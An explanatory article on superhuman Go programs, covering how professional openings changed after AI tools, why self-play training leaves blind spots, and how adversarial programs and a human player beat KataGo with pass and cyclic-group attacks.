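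Some human conventions therefore reflected real knowledge of the game. The joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered are good candidates, because two very different ways of learning led to them. The joseki it discarded are harder to judge. It may have dropped one because it is a mistake or because an alternative is very slightly better, and we can't tell which from how often it played the sequence. The program's preferences were also wrong at times, as they were ten hours into training.

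Self-play also did not rediscover everything human players knew. The "flying dagger" is a very complicated joseki that strong human players know well. It was a known weakness of earlier Go programs, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, and KataGo had to train on manually constructed positions to correct it.

### How professional play changed

Professionals began learning from programs almost at once. Leela, the first strong program available to the public, was released in February 2017, eight months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The early changes in human play therefore cannot all be due to programs that learned without human games. Studies of professional Go measure the influence of superhuman programs in general.

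Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) examined 750,990 moves played by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 games before and after this release. For each move, they measured the difference in the chance of winning between the player's choice and the move the program rated best. They analysed 30 moves per game, though a professional game usually lasts more than 200. The final version of the paper, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, appeared in 2025.

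The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two percentage points above the old level in less than two years. It also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. A two-point gain matters because a player makes many moves in a game and can lose a little on each.

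A rise after 2017 could also have come from better training methods or a strong new generation of players. The same review describes a natural experiment by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who studied Korean players with no access to the programs while serving in the army. The soldiers' play did not improve significantly, while that of their peers with access did. This makes the programs a more likely cause of the improvement, unless army life held the soldiers back in other ways.

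Beheim reports that Shin and colleagues also found a marked increase in new opening variations in professional games from 2018 to 2021, together with better moves. According to *Computers and chess masters*, more novelty went with higher decision quality after the programs arrived. This correlation fits the idea that players used the programs to explore, but a player who memorises a program's newest variation also produces a move that is both new and good.

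These studies share a limitation. They judge human moves with a program, so "better" means closer to what a program would choose. This is reasonable on the whole, since the programs beat every professional. But if a program misjudges some class of positions and players adopt its mistake, the mistake will count as an improvement.

### Better joseki, fewer of them

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied how joseki changed across almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board, found 80,952 of them, and calculated each pattern's share of each year's total.

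Professionals played the old favourite patterns much less soon after Leela's release. Of the five patterns they played most in the later period, four had previously been rare. The most popular rose from practically 0% to 18.7% of all standard patterns. According to a program's estimates of the chance of winning, the new patterns also leave the players more evenly placed, as a joseki should.

Variety fell at the same time. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns of each year had made up between 8% and 13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It adds up the squares of all the shares:

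HHI = Σ (share of pattern i)²

The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Those values correspond to 200 and 20 joseki used equally often, so the effective number of joseki in professional play fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten opening patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten made up 4.02% and 2.48%. Programs don't explain their recommendations, and Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better able to work out the reasons. Professionals now spend less time on these opening patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they can't prepare every move in advance.

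The change looks smaller when seen over four centuries. Beheim analysed 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024, concentrating on the first two moves, one by each player. If rotated and mirrored boards count as the same, only 256 different pairs occur, and eight of them cover 90% of the games. He measured how quickly openings changed by comparing the distribution of pairs in each period with the distribution in the previous period. The difference jumped in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo.

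Human players had made much larger changes to openings on their own. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen abandoned openings that had been standard for generations and tried radically new ones. Beheim finds nothing comparable after 2016. Variety in the first two moves reached its lowest point in 2012, before the programs arrived, and rose moderately when they did. The main families of openings are still those that players developed during the 20th century.

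The two studies are consistent because they look at different parts of the opening. The first two moves determine which corner points the players occupy, and joseki are the sequences that follow there. Professionals have largely kept the old starting points and replaced many of the continuations. They probably didn't keep the starting points out of habit, since the same players quickly gave up their favourite joseki. More likely, the programs' evaluations showed fewer faults in the starting points. AlphaGo Zero's development looks similar at the 3-3 invasion, where it settled on a move that professionals already played and then changed the continuation.

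Professional Go players now follow conventions they took from programs. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train daily with KataGo and similar programs, and many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time. That figure isn't comparable to AlphaGo Zero's 49% match with professional moves, because such percentages depend on the program and the positions counted.

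This copying also makes agreement between people and programs harder to interpret. Before 2017, agreement meant that they had reached the same move separately, but in games since then, the player may have learned the move from a program. A program trained to imitate today's professionals would also pick up habits that came from self-play.

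## Why can a program that trains only against itself keep weaknesses?

### What self-play promises in theory

In theory, self-play can lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy σ falls short of that:

exploitability(σ) = max over π of u(π, σ) − v\*

Here u(π, σ) is the average result for an opponent playing strategy π against σ. The maximum is the result for the opponent that does best against σ, and v\* is the value of the game under perfect play. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, v\* is 0. Exploitability then ranges from 0, when no opponent can win more games than it loses, to 1, when some opponent wins every game, even if that opponent plays badly against everyone else.

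Nobody can calculate a program's exploitability in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but every opponent that beats the program sets a lower limit. If an opponent wins 97% of its games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03, or 0.94. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The replica's exploitability was therefore at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it. But a long winning record sets no upper limit, because the program may never have played the opponent that would do best against it.

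The theoretical promise also depends on which opponents the program learns to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always finds the best answer to the opponent's latest move goes round in a circle. A player who answers the average of all past moves behaves differently:

| Round | Answer to the latest move | Answer to the average of all past moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | Paper |
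| 3 | Scissors | Paper |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors |
| 7 | Rock | Rock |
| 8 | Paper | Rock |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock |
| 10 | Rock | Paper |

(When two answers are equally good, the player in the last column switches to the new one.)

In the middle column, each move beats the one before it, but the player is no harder to beat in round 10 than in round 1. The right-hand column contains four rocks, three papers and three scissors. The best reply to that mixture is paper, which gains only 0.1 per game on average. After 100 rounds the gain falls to 0.01. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play and have proved that in two-player games of this kind the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

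AlphaGo Zero's training is closer to the middle column. It trains on its latest 500,000 games, which come from several versions of the network, but in each game a version plays a copy of itself, so no version has to learn to beat all the earlier ones. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) still lists overfitting and cycling among the known faults of self-play, and names averaging and varied populations of players as ways to stabilise it.

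### Do cycles disappear as players get stronger?

A game is transitive if stronger players reliably beat weaker ones, so that a single rating per player predicts every result. Elo ratings assume this, and Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play "assumes transitivity" too, meaning that if each new version beats the last, it should also beat all earlier versions. They prove that any two-player symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, which ratings capture, and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others.

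The attacks on KataGo produced such a cycle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the program trained to attack KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. If each of these results were certain, all three players would win half their games, and an Elo calculation would give them the same rating.

To see how much cycles can hurt, Balduzzi and colleagues tried self-play on Colonel Blotto. In this game, two players secretly divide 10 coins each among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. A split of 5–5–0 loses to 6–0–4, which loses to 0–4–6, which loses to 5–5–0. The final player from self-play did worse than the groups of players that three other methods produced. But when the researchers kept every player that self-play had generated along the way, the group slightly outperformed two of those methods, so in Blotto, at least, self-play had found useful strategies and later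 dropped them.

This might be less of a problem in Go. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that cycles become rarer at high levels of skill. They compared a game to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at each level. The top is widest in the middle, where players can be equally strong in many different ways, and narrows towards perfect play. They also proved that Go has very long cycles, but among weak strategies.

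Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that, in one billion games, cycles were most common at middling ratings and less common towards the top and bottom. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

There is much less evidence for full-sized Go. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of nine games, but their Go players used a 3 × 3 board. They also warn that learning algorithms may be more prone to cycles than people are. In their experiments, small populations of learning players cycled while large ones converged, and ordinary self-play has a population of one.

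Sampling can also hide cycles, as Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. If a sample contains only players of rock and paper, paper looks stronger, and the cycle appears only when someone plays scissors. Human games are a sample of people trying to play well against everyone they meet. Cycles may be rare among top players of this kind, but a program is safe from exploitation only if it can also handle opponents unlike anyone in the sample. Wang and colleagues treat their attack as evidence against the expectation that results involving a player as strong as KataGo would be mostly transitive.

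Go also differs from rock-paper-scissors in that players take turns and see the whole board, which should help self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, both players move at the same time, so every fixed choice loses to something and only a random mixture is safe. Each Go position has a definite result under perfect play, and no opponent could exploit a program that always evaluated positions correctly. KataGo can therefore be part of a cycle only because it makes mistakes, and the existence of cycles does not explain why those mistakes remain after millions of training games.

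### How both sides come to share an error

A program that trains only against itself can keep weaknesses because both players use the same network and therefore misjudge the same positions. In Go, for example, both might rate a certain kind of white group as safe when Black can capture it.

1. White leaves the group undefended, because the network gives defensive moves a low probability.
2. Black leaves it alone as well, because the network rates an attack as a waste of moves.
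3. The group is still on the board when the game ends. Its points count for White, who usually wins.
4. The program stores the positions from this game with a White win as the result. The stored search probabilities give almost nothing to the capturing move.
5. Training moves the network's value towards that result and its move probabilities towards those of the search. The next network rates the group as safe with more confidence, and the loop starts again.

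The value can end up almost as wrong as possible. Let q be the share of these games in which Black captures the group and wins, and suppose that White wins the rest. White's average result is then (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. The squared-error term in the loss is smallest when the network's value equals this average. If Black finds the capture in 1% of games, the network learns a value of 0.98 for White. Under perfect play White would lose, so the correct value is −1 and the error is 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. The network has correctly learned how games between copies of itself end, but those results differ from the result under perfect play.

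Self-play does correct many mistakes, usually working backwards from the end of the game. The rules determine who has won a finished game, so the network can learn to judge positions just before the end and then use those values to judge earlier ones. If random noise leads Black to try the capture and it works, the stored result and the search probabilities both favour the attack. Black then tries it more often and q rises, which reverses the loop.

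This is probably how AlphaGo Zero stopped regularly playing the weak corner move it played after ten hours of training. Corners come up in every game, and an opponent can take advantage of a wasted move there with ordinary good play. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play will usually have found any easy-to-find exploit and taught the program to resist it. The errors that remain in a finished program therefore tend to be ones that are hard to punish or that seldom come up.

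A mistake is hard to punish if doing so takes a long sequence of accurate moves. If a capture takes ten such moves and the program finds each with a probability of one half, it completes about one attempt in 1,000. The other attempts look like failed attacks, and training on them teaches the program not to start the capture. Noise helps little, because it can lead the program to try the first move without leading it to the nine that have to follow.

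### Positions that seldom come up

A program can play millions of games against itself and still never find the right response to a rare pattern. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run produced 4.9 million games. A pattern that appears in one game per 100,000 would occur in about 49 of them, and in about five of the 500,000 games from which the program draws its training positions at any one time. If the program finds the right response in only 1% of games with the pattern, there is a 61% chance that it never finds that response during the run.

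The pattern is even rarer among positions than among games. Suppose games last 200 moves and the pattern stays on the board for 20 of them. It then appears in about one position per million, so training draws such a position about once every 490 batches of 2,048 positions. Even if every stored result were correct, an error of 1.98 in those positions would add only about 0.000004 to the average squared error. The network can reduce its loss far more by improving slightly on common positions.

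Networks usually handle rare positions by generalising from common ones. A Go program has to do this because every long game reaches positions it has never seen. For example, a large group with plenty of space around it is nearly always safe, and a network can apply this rule to groups whose shapes are new to it. But the same rule will mislead it about a rare shape that looks safe and isn't, and a handful of training games may not be enough to teach it the exception.

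More training helps less than would be expected from the number of games. The strongest KataGo network at the time of the attacks had trained on 56.6 million games, in which a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 games would appear about 566 times. But the rate depends on how the program plays, and a program that learns to play other shapes will encounter the pattern even less often. An opponent with different aims may be able to produce it in every game. The attack by Wang and colleagues exploits groups that form a closed ring, which they describe as very uncommon in normal play.

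### How search can overlook the right move

Tree search should catch some of these errors, but it can take a long time to reach a move that the network rates as unlikely. Take the selection rule Q + U with its exploration constant c set to 1. The search has a main move with an average value of 0.6, to which the network gave a probability of 0.5. The move that would refute the opponent's play has a probability of 0.01 and no visits yet, so its value counts as 0. After N visits, nearly all of them to the main move, the two totals are

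main move: 0.6 + 0.5 · √N / (1 + N)

untried move: 0.01 · √N

AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits for each move in training. After that many visits, the main move scores 0.61 and the untried move 0.40. The untried move catches up only after about 3,700 visits, so until then the search passes over it without having evaluated it.

The random noise that AlphaGo Zero adds during training can make the search try the move sooner. If the noise gives the move a value of 0.2, its probability rises to 0.75 · 0.01 + 0.25 · 0.2, or 0.0575, and the search tries it after about 120 visits. But the noise applies only to the current position. If the refutation comes two or three moves later, the search has to find it without added noise.

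KataGo treats untried moves more generously. According to Wang and colleagues, it starts them from the average value of the current position, minus a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the likely moves:

starting value = average value of the position − β · √(total probability of the moves already tried)

If β is 0.2, an invented figure, the move in the example starts at about 0.46 instead of 0, and the search tries it after roughly 290 visits.

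But on the first visit, the search uses the same network to evaluate the resulting position, and a network that rates the opponent's group as safe will probably give the attack a low value. If that value is −0.4, the search won't visit the move a second time until it has made about 40,000 visits in total, or a third time until about 90,000, as long as neither value changes. A refutation that only shows its strength several moves later may need many such visits. Wu set a minimum number of simulations for moves tried at the root to reduce this problem.

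A large search can still find such moves, especially when the refutation is short. But the network learns from training games, which use much smaller searches.

### Weaknesses that people already knew about

Go players and programmers had noticed several failures before anyone trained a program to attack KataGo. Wang and colleagues compiled a list, largely from conversations with Wu.

Ladders are the simplest case. They hardly branch but can last for dozens of moves. Many programs misjudged ladders, especially early in training, and some still did so with thousands of visits per move. Wu's hand-coded ladder markers solved the problem in KataGo.

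Programs also sometimes missed captures that they or their opponent could make on the next move. The known examples involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations, which an intermediate player would have judged correctly. KataGo's liberty markers reduce this problem. This repair and the one for ladders both depend on a person knowing that liberties and ladders matter.

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, the joseki that KataGo had to learn from manually added positions, is a different problem. Some of its variations require one particular, unusual move, and a player who misses it falls behind. A network gives this kind of move a low probability. Other programs still play some of these variations poorly.

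In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Self-play programs get no special training against this strategy because neither side would normally try it in their games. It occasionally wins, but games are long enough that the program will often make a good move that happens to break the symmetry. Wang and colleagues don't mention a fix, and the strategy isn't reliable enough to need one urgently.

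Another weakness is that AlphaZero-type programs start to play extremely badly when every move seems almost certain to lose, as Wu wrote in 2019 on the blog of his employer, Jane Street. Their training rewards only winning, so nearly all moves look equally bad. KataGo plays better in these positions because it also tries to improve the score, which still differs between good and bad moves. This made it popular for handicap games, in which the stronger player starts at a large disadvantage.

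### The hardest problem in Go

The same blog post describes an experiment that comes close to testing the rarity explanation. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem involves strange shapes and races between huge groups in which a single liberty matters, and early choices can matter 100 moves later. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program, including KataGo after its 19-day run, had failed at it almost completely.

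Wu took the network from the end of that run and trained it for another week on the same 28 GPUs. It still learned by self-play, with small changes, but about 70% of the games now started from positions in the problem. One in six of these used the original position. The rest started at random points in variations people had proposed over the years, or in lines KataGo had come to choose. Wu didn't give the program people's opinions about the best moves or who was winning. He also adjusted komi to make each starting position roughly even by KataGo's estimate, so the program had to get the score exactly right to win.

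By the end of the week, KataGo seemed to handle the problem well. It had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, although one of the strangest, the *guzumi* move, appeared only in the last few days. It also suggested new moves along the main line that led to a White win by 1 or 2 points, whereas the best human solution had Black winning by 3. Its evaluations were still imperfect, and in some variations it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

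The experiment suggests that the program had struggled with the problem because ordinary self-play never led to such positions, and that the network and learning method could handle them. People supplied the starting positions, and the program learned on its own how to play from them. Wu calls the run informal, and it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the human variations contributed. He did not know whether a program that started only from the original position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

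Superhuman Go programs were already known to handle long-range fights and unusual shapes poorly. Wu suspected that these weaknesses came partly from too little exploration during training. He compared them with the failures of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

### A position that KataGo loses against itself

Another weakness comes from a position that people built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones, with a large white group to their right. If White plays in a gap between two columns, Black must connect them at once. If White plays anywhere else, Black can join another pair of columns. Once all the columns are connected, they surround the white group, and Black wins by capturing it.

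A person can follow this rule without reading ahead. But when Wang and colleagues had KataGo play both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. They suspect the length of the task caused the losses, since Black has to respond correctly every time and a single mistake lets White through. A player who answers each threat correctly 95% of the time will survive ten threats in only 60% of games. The position is unlike anything from a real game, so the result is little evidence of how often KataGo would fail in a match.

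The position is unusual among KataGo's failures because White wins many of the games even when KataGo plays both sides. Self-play from this position would therefore produce plenty of evidence that Black's moves were wrong, but ordinary training games never reach it.

Wang and colleagues doubt that people can repair such weaknesses one at a time, because somebody has to notice each one first. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weaknesses that the attacks uncovered in 2022.

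## How was KataGo beaten by programs that play Go badly?

Wang and colleagues trained two Go programs solely to beat KataGo, and both can do so even though they lose to amateurs. The pass-adversary gets KataGo to pass too early and lose on the final count. The cyclic-adversary captures a large group that KataGo could easily have saved.

### How the attackers trained

Like any Go player, an adversary can only place a stone or pass. Its one advantage is that it can run KataGo's network on any position, though it cannot read the weights. Security researchers call this gray-box access. KataGo's weights are also frozen, so it doesn't learn from its defeats.

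The adversary's training loop is close to KataGo's own, but the adversary plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because its task is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also needed a modified tree search. Ordinary tree search uses one network for both sides, so it predicts that the opponent will play the replies that network rates highly. The modified search uses the adversary's network for the adversary's moves and draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network.

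Suppose, for example, that the adversary can set a trap that wins the game if KataGo ignores it and loses the game if KataGo defends. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary search soon finds the defence and values the trap near −1. If KataGo's network gives the defence a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search values the same trap at 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the adversary sets it.

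This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every reply it considers, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They trained both adversaries with the version that needs less computation.

Wang and colleagues started each adversary from random weights. Their own rules barred them from copying KataGo's weights, and they thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to find weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. The adversary's network was also small, with 6 blocks to KataGo's 40, and it takes about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

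A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, so it would learn very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's extra training targets, such as ownership, let the adversary learn from lost games too. Wang and colleagues also raised the difficulty in stages. The adversary first played an early KataGo network and moved on to a later one once it won more than half its games. For the cyclic-adversary, they then increased KataGo's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase.

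Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, because this shows that it exploits a particular weakness. They would hesitate to call it an attack if someone beat KataGo by training a better Go program. They also tracked the computing their adversary used, to rule out that it won simply by training for longer than KataGo had.

### The pass attack

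The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In a typical game, the adversary surrounds one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger and a human player would regard those stones as dead. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, and the game ends. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody. The scattered stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

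Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move in each game, KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86 points. Its network still estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points.

Even very simple programs could exploit this habit. Wang and colleagues wrote one that plays random legal moves and passes when passing would win. It won every game against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training when that network played without search. The strongest network did better against random moves but still lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that plays at random around the edge of the board. Most of these simple programs' wins came from the komi that White receives.

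A little search makes the pass attack much less effective. The adversary won 15% of its games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so the pass attack never beat a superhuman opponent.

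They also stopped the pass-adversary with a simple rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside completely secure territory. With this patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against it and was almost as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search. But the patched program plays on long after a game is decided, and it can no longer pass in a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to beat it by setting up such standoffs.

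### Did KataGo really make a mistake?

The first draft by Wang and colleagues, published in November 2022, described only the pass attack. Some Go players dismissed the attack as a quirk of one set of rules, according to the forum post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). Two human players would have agreed at the end of the game that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. On this view, the adversary had exploited a difference between two scoring conventions, and KataGo had evaluated the position correctly.

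Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. The network receives the current rules as an input, and it trained on many rule sets, of which this one was at least as common as any other. KataGo has optional features for playing in a more human way, including one that encourages it to pass when a game looks finished, but Wang and colleagues switched these off.

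The rules used in the pass attack were at least as common in KataGo's training as any others, which is a good answer to the suggestion that KataGo had been set up wrongly. But Wu estimated that these exact rules made up only a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% if rules with unimportant differences also count. The attack shows that KataGo sometimes fails to apply the scoring rules it has been given, but not that it misjudges which stones can live, which is what Go players care about.

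The cyclic attack avoids this objection because it wins by capturing stones. A player whose group is captured loses the stones and usually the territory around them, whichever scoring method is used. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic-adversary against the patched KataGo, which can't lose by passing early, and checked that the adversary didn't win any games that way. People have since used the same attack successfully in ordinary games on public servers.

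### The cyclic attack

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed ring. The attack produces three layers: some of the adversary's stones in the middle, a ring of KataGo's stones around them, and more of the adversary's stones outside. This simplified position, which does not come from a real game, shows the last moment before the capture:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X .
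O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

Black (X) has a ring of 16 stones whose only liberty is the gap on the right. If it is White's turn, White can play there and capture the whole ring. If it is Black's turn, Black can play in the centre and capture the eight white stones inside, which gives the ring plenty of liberties. KataGo often reaches positions like this while it still has time to save the ring, but plays somewhere else.

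The attack also works when KataGo searches far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. These are the results against the unpatched program, with the adversary using 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Implied lower limit on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.946 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
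| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last column is again calculated assuming an even game. At 4,096 visits, for example, the limit is 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

The figure for 4,096 visits is precise, because with 1,000 games chance could have moved the win rate by only about one percentage point either way. The figure for 10 million visits is much less certain because it comes from only 50 games. The true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which would put the lower limit between 0.16 and 0.68. Even so, the adversary probably wins more than half its games at that setting, where KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer.

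Against the patched program with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Its wins and losses both tend to be large. Of ten such games on the team's web page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

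### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used for KataGo. It played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but each game in the later stages took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so much. Attackers could have stopped sooner, because the adversary had used only 7.6% of KataGo's computing when it was already winning 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

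The ring strategy emerged gradually. An expert player on the team reviewed games from the whole training run and saw no consistent plan in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large groups that had few liberties and setting up several ko fights around them. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings, but it did not start to win consistently against KataGo with search until near 500 million steps, when its traps took longer to close.

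As the adversary improved against the strongest network, it got worse against an early, weak one. According to the expert, this happened because the early network, like human beginners, plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the endangered group. The strongest network has learned that such moves waste points, so it does not defend the group.

### Why more search does not solve the problem

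Search does help KataGo against this attack, as the adversary's falling win rates show. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, which it had missed with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, its top choice was a winning move in eight of the ten.

But an adversary that trains against deeper search learns to set traps that take more moves to close. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 in games against KataGo with less search and 8.4 in games against KataGo with 10 million visits. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. When they let it search each position with a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

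The adversary gains little from searching further. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may even have hurt. It is strong because it can predict what KataGo will overlook, and more search does not improve those predictions.

### One game, move by move

The same expert analysed a game in which KataGo, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move, played Black against the cyclic-adversary. Readers don't need a kyu or dan rank to follow the game, because the decisive mistake is simple.

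The adversary's opening moves are poor. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human player in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage.

On move 20, White starts a sequence that leaves it with a small square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. White plays most of its other moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which gives Black the centre. The expert suspects this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there seems safe.

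On move 74, White begins to use the dead stones. Black's stones surround them, and over more than 100 moves White builds a second wall around Black. Meanwhile, Black's stones link up into a loop around the white group in the top left.

Until White plays move 189, Black can still save the loop, and doing so would win the game by a huge margin. The expert thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find a saving move. KataGo doesn't play one, and after move 189 Black can no longer save the loop. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black never has a chance to recover.

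In other games too, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate then drops suddenly, often just one move before the capture. It misjudges these positions because of how its network processes closed loops.

The adversary also makes mistakes. The expert looked at ten games the adversary lost and in all of them found a ring, or one that was a single stone short of complete. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it, sometimes because it modelled KataGo as playing without search and so did not predict a defence. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a game it was winning.

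### How weak are the adversaries?

Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. He beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the pass-adversary overwhelmingly.

The team also put the cyclic-adversary on the public server KGS for a month, which gave stronger evidence than a few games by one person. It played more than 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Kyu ranks count down as players improve, from about 30 for a complete beginner to 1, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks.

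However, the adversary treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo, so, as the team notes on its page *Human games*, its model of Tony Wang was wrong. With a better model, it might have done somewhat better against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that the difference would be large, because the adversary does not even work equally well against different versions of KataGo.

### Do other programs have the same weakness?

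Wang and colleagues played the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both programs were probably superhuman at the settings used, which allowed up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF.

| Opponent | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% |

These results alone set no useful limit on exploitability, because an opponent that loses most of its games gains nothing overall. They are still surprising for a player of about 17 kyu, since even the best professionals almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves when it was playing a different program.

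People have since adapted the attack more successfully and, according to Wang and colleagues, used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), describes this as a similar blind spot in several programs. The blind spot is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to KataGo, such as its inputs for liberties and ladders.

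Timbers and colleagues trained a program that beat a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's own design. Their method, approximate best response, likewise uses the opponent's network during search and raises the amount of search in stages. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, Timbers and colleagues say they used the original AlphaZero code and checked with two of its authors that the copy was exact. The result is therefore the best available evidence about AlphaZero itself, but the win rates don't show whether rings were involved.

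Their 65% win rate at 800 visits is more impressive the stronger the replica is, but the replica has never played a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of results, starting from the programs GnuGo and Pachi and from Lee Sedol. The estimates ranged from around the 300th best player in the world to slightly better than any human. The attack on KataGo works even when KataGo's strength is well above that range.

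Lan and colleagues instead added two moves to a position, chosen so that KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning hardly changed when it searched with 800 visits. With fewer than 50 visits, KataGo then played badly. Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic. The network also sees the preceding moves, which make it appear that KataGo itself has just played a poor move. And an attacker who could decide KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' result shows that small changes can mislead the network when it searches little, but not that an opponent could win games this way.

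### People who use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that had no connection with the team and was then the strongest program available there. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

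Pelrine's plan has three stages:

1. Set up a small group and let the program surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger and defends.

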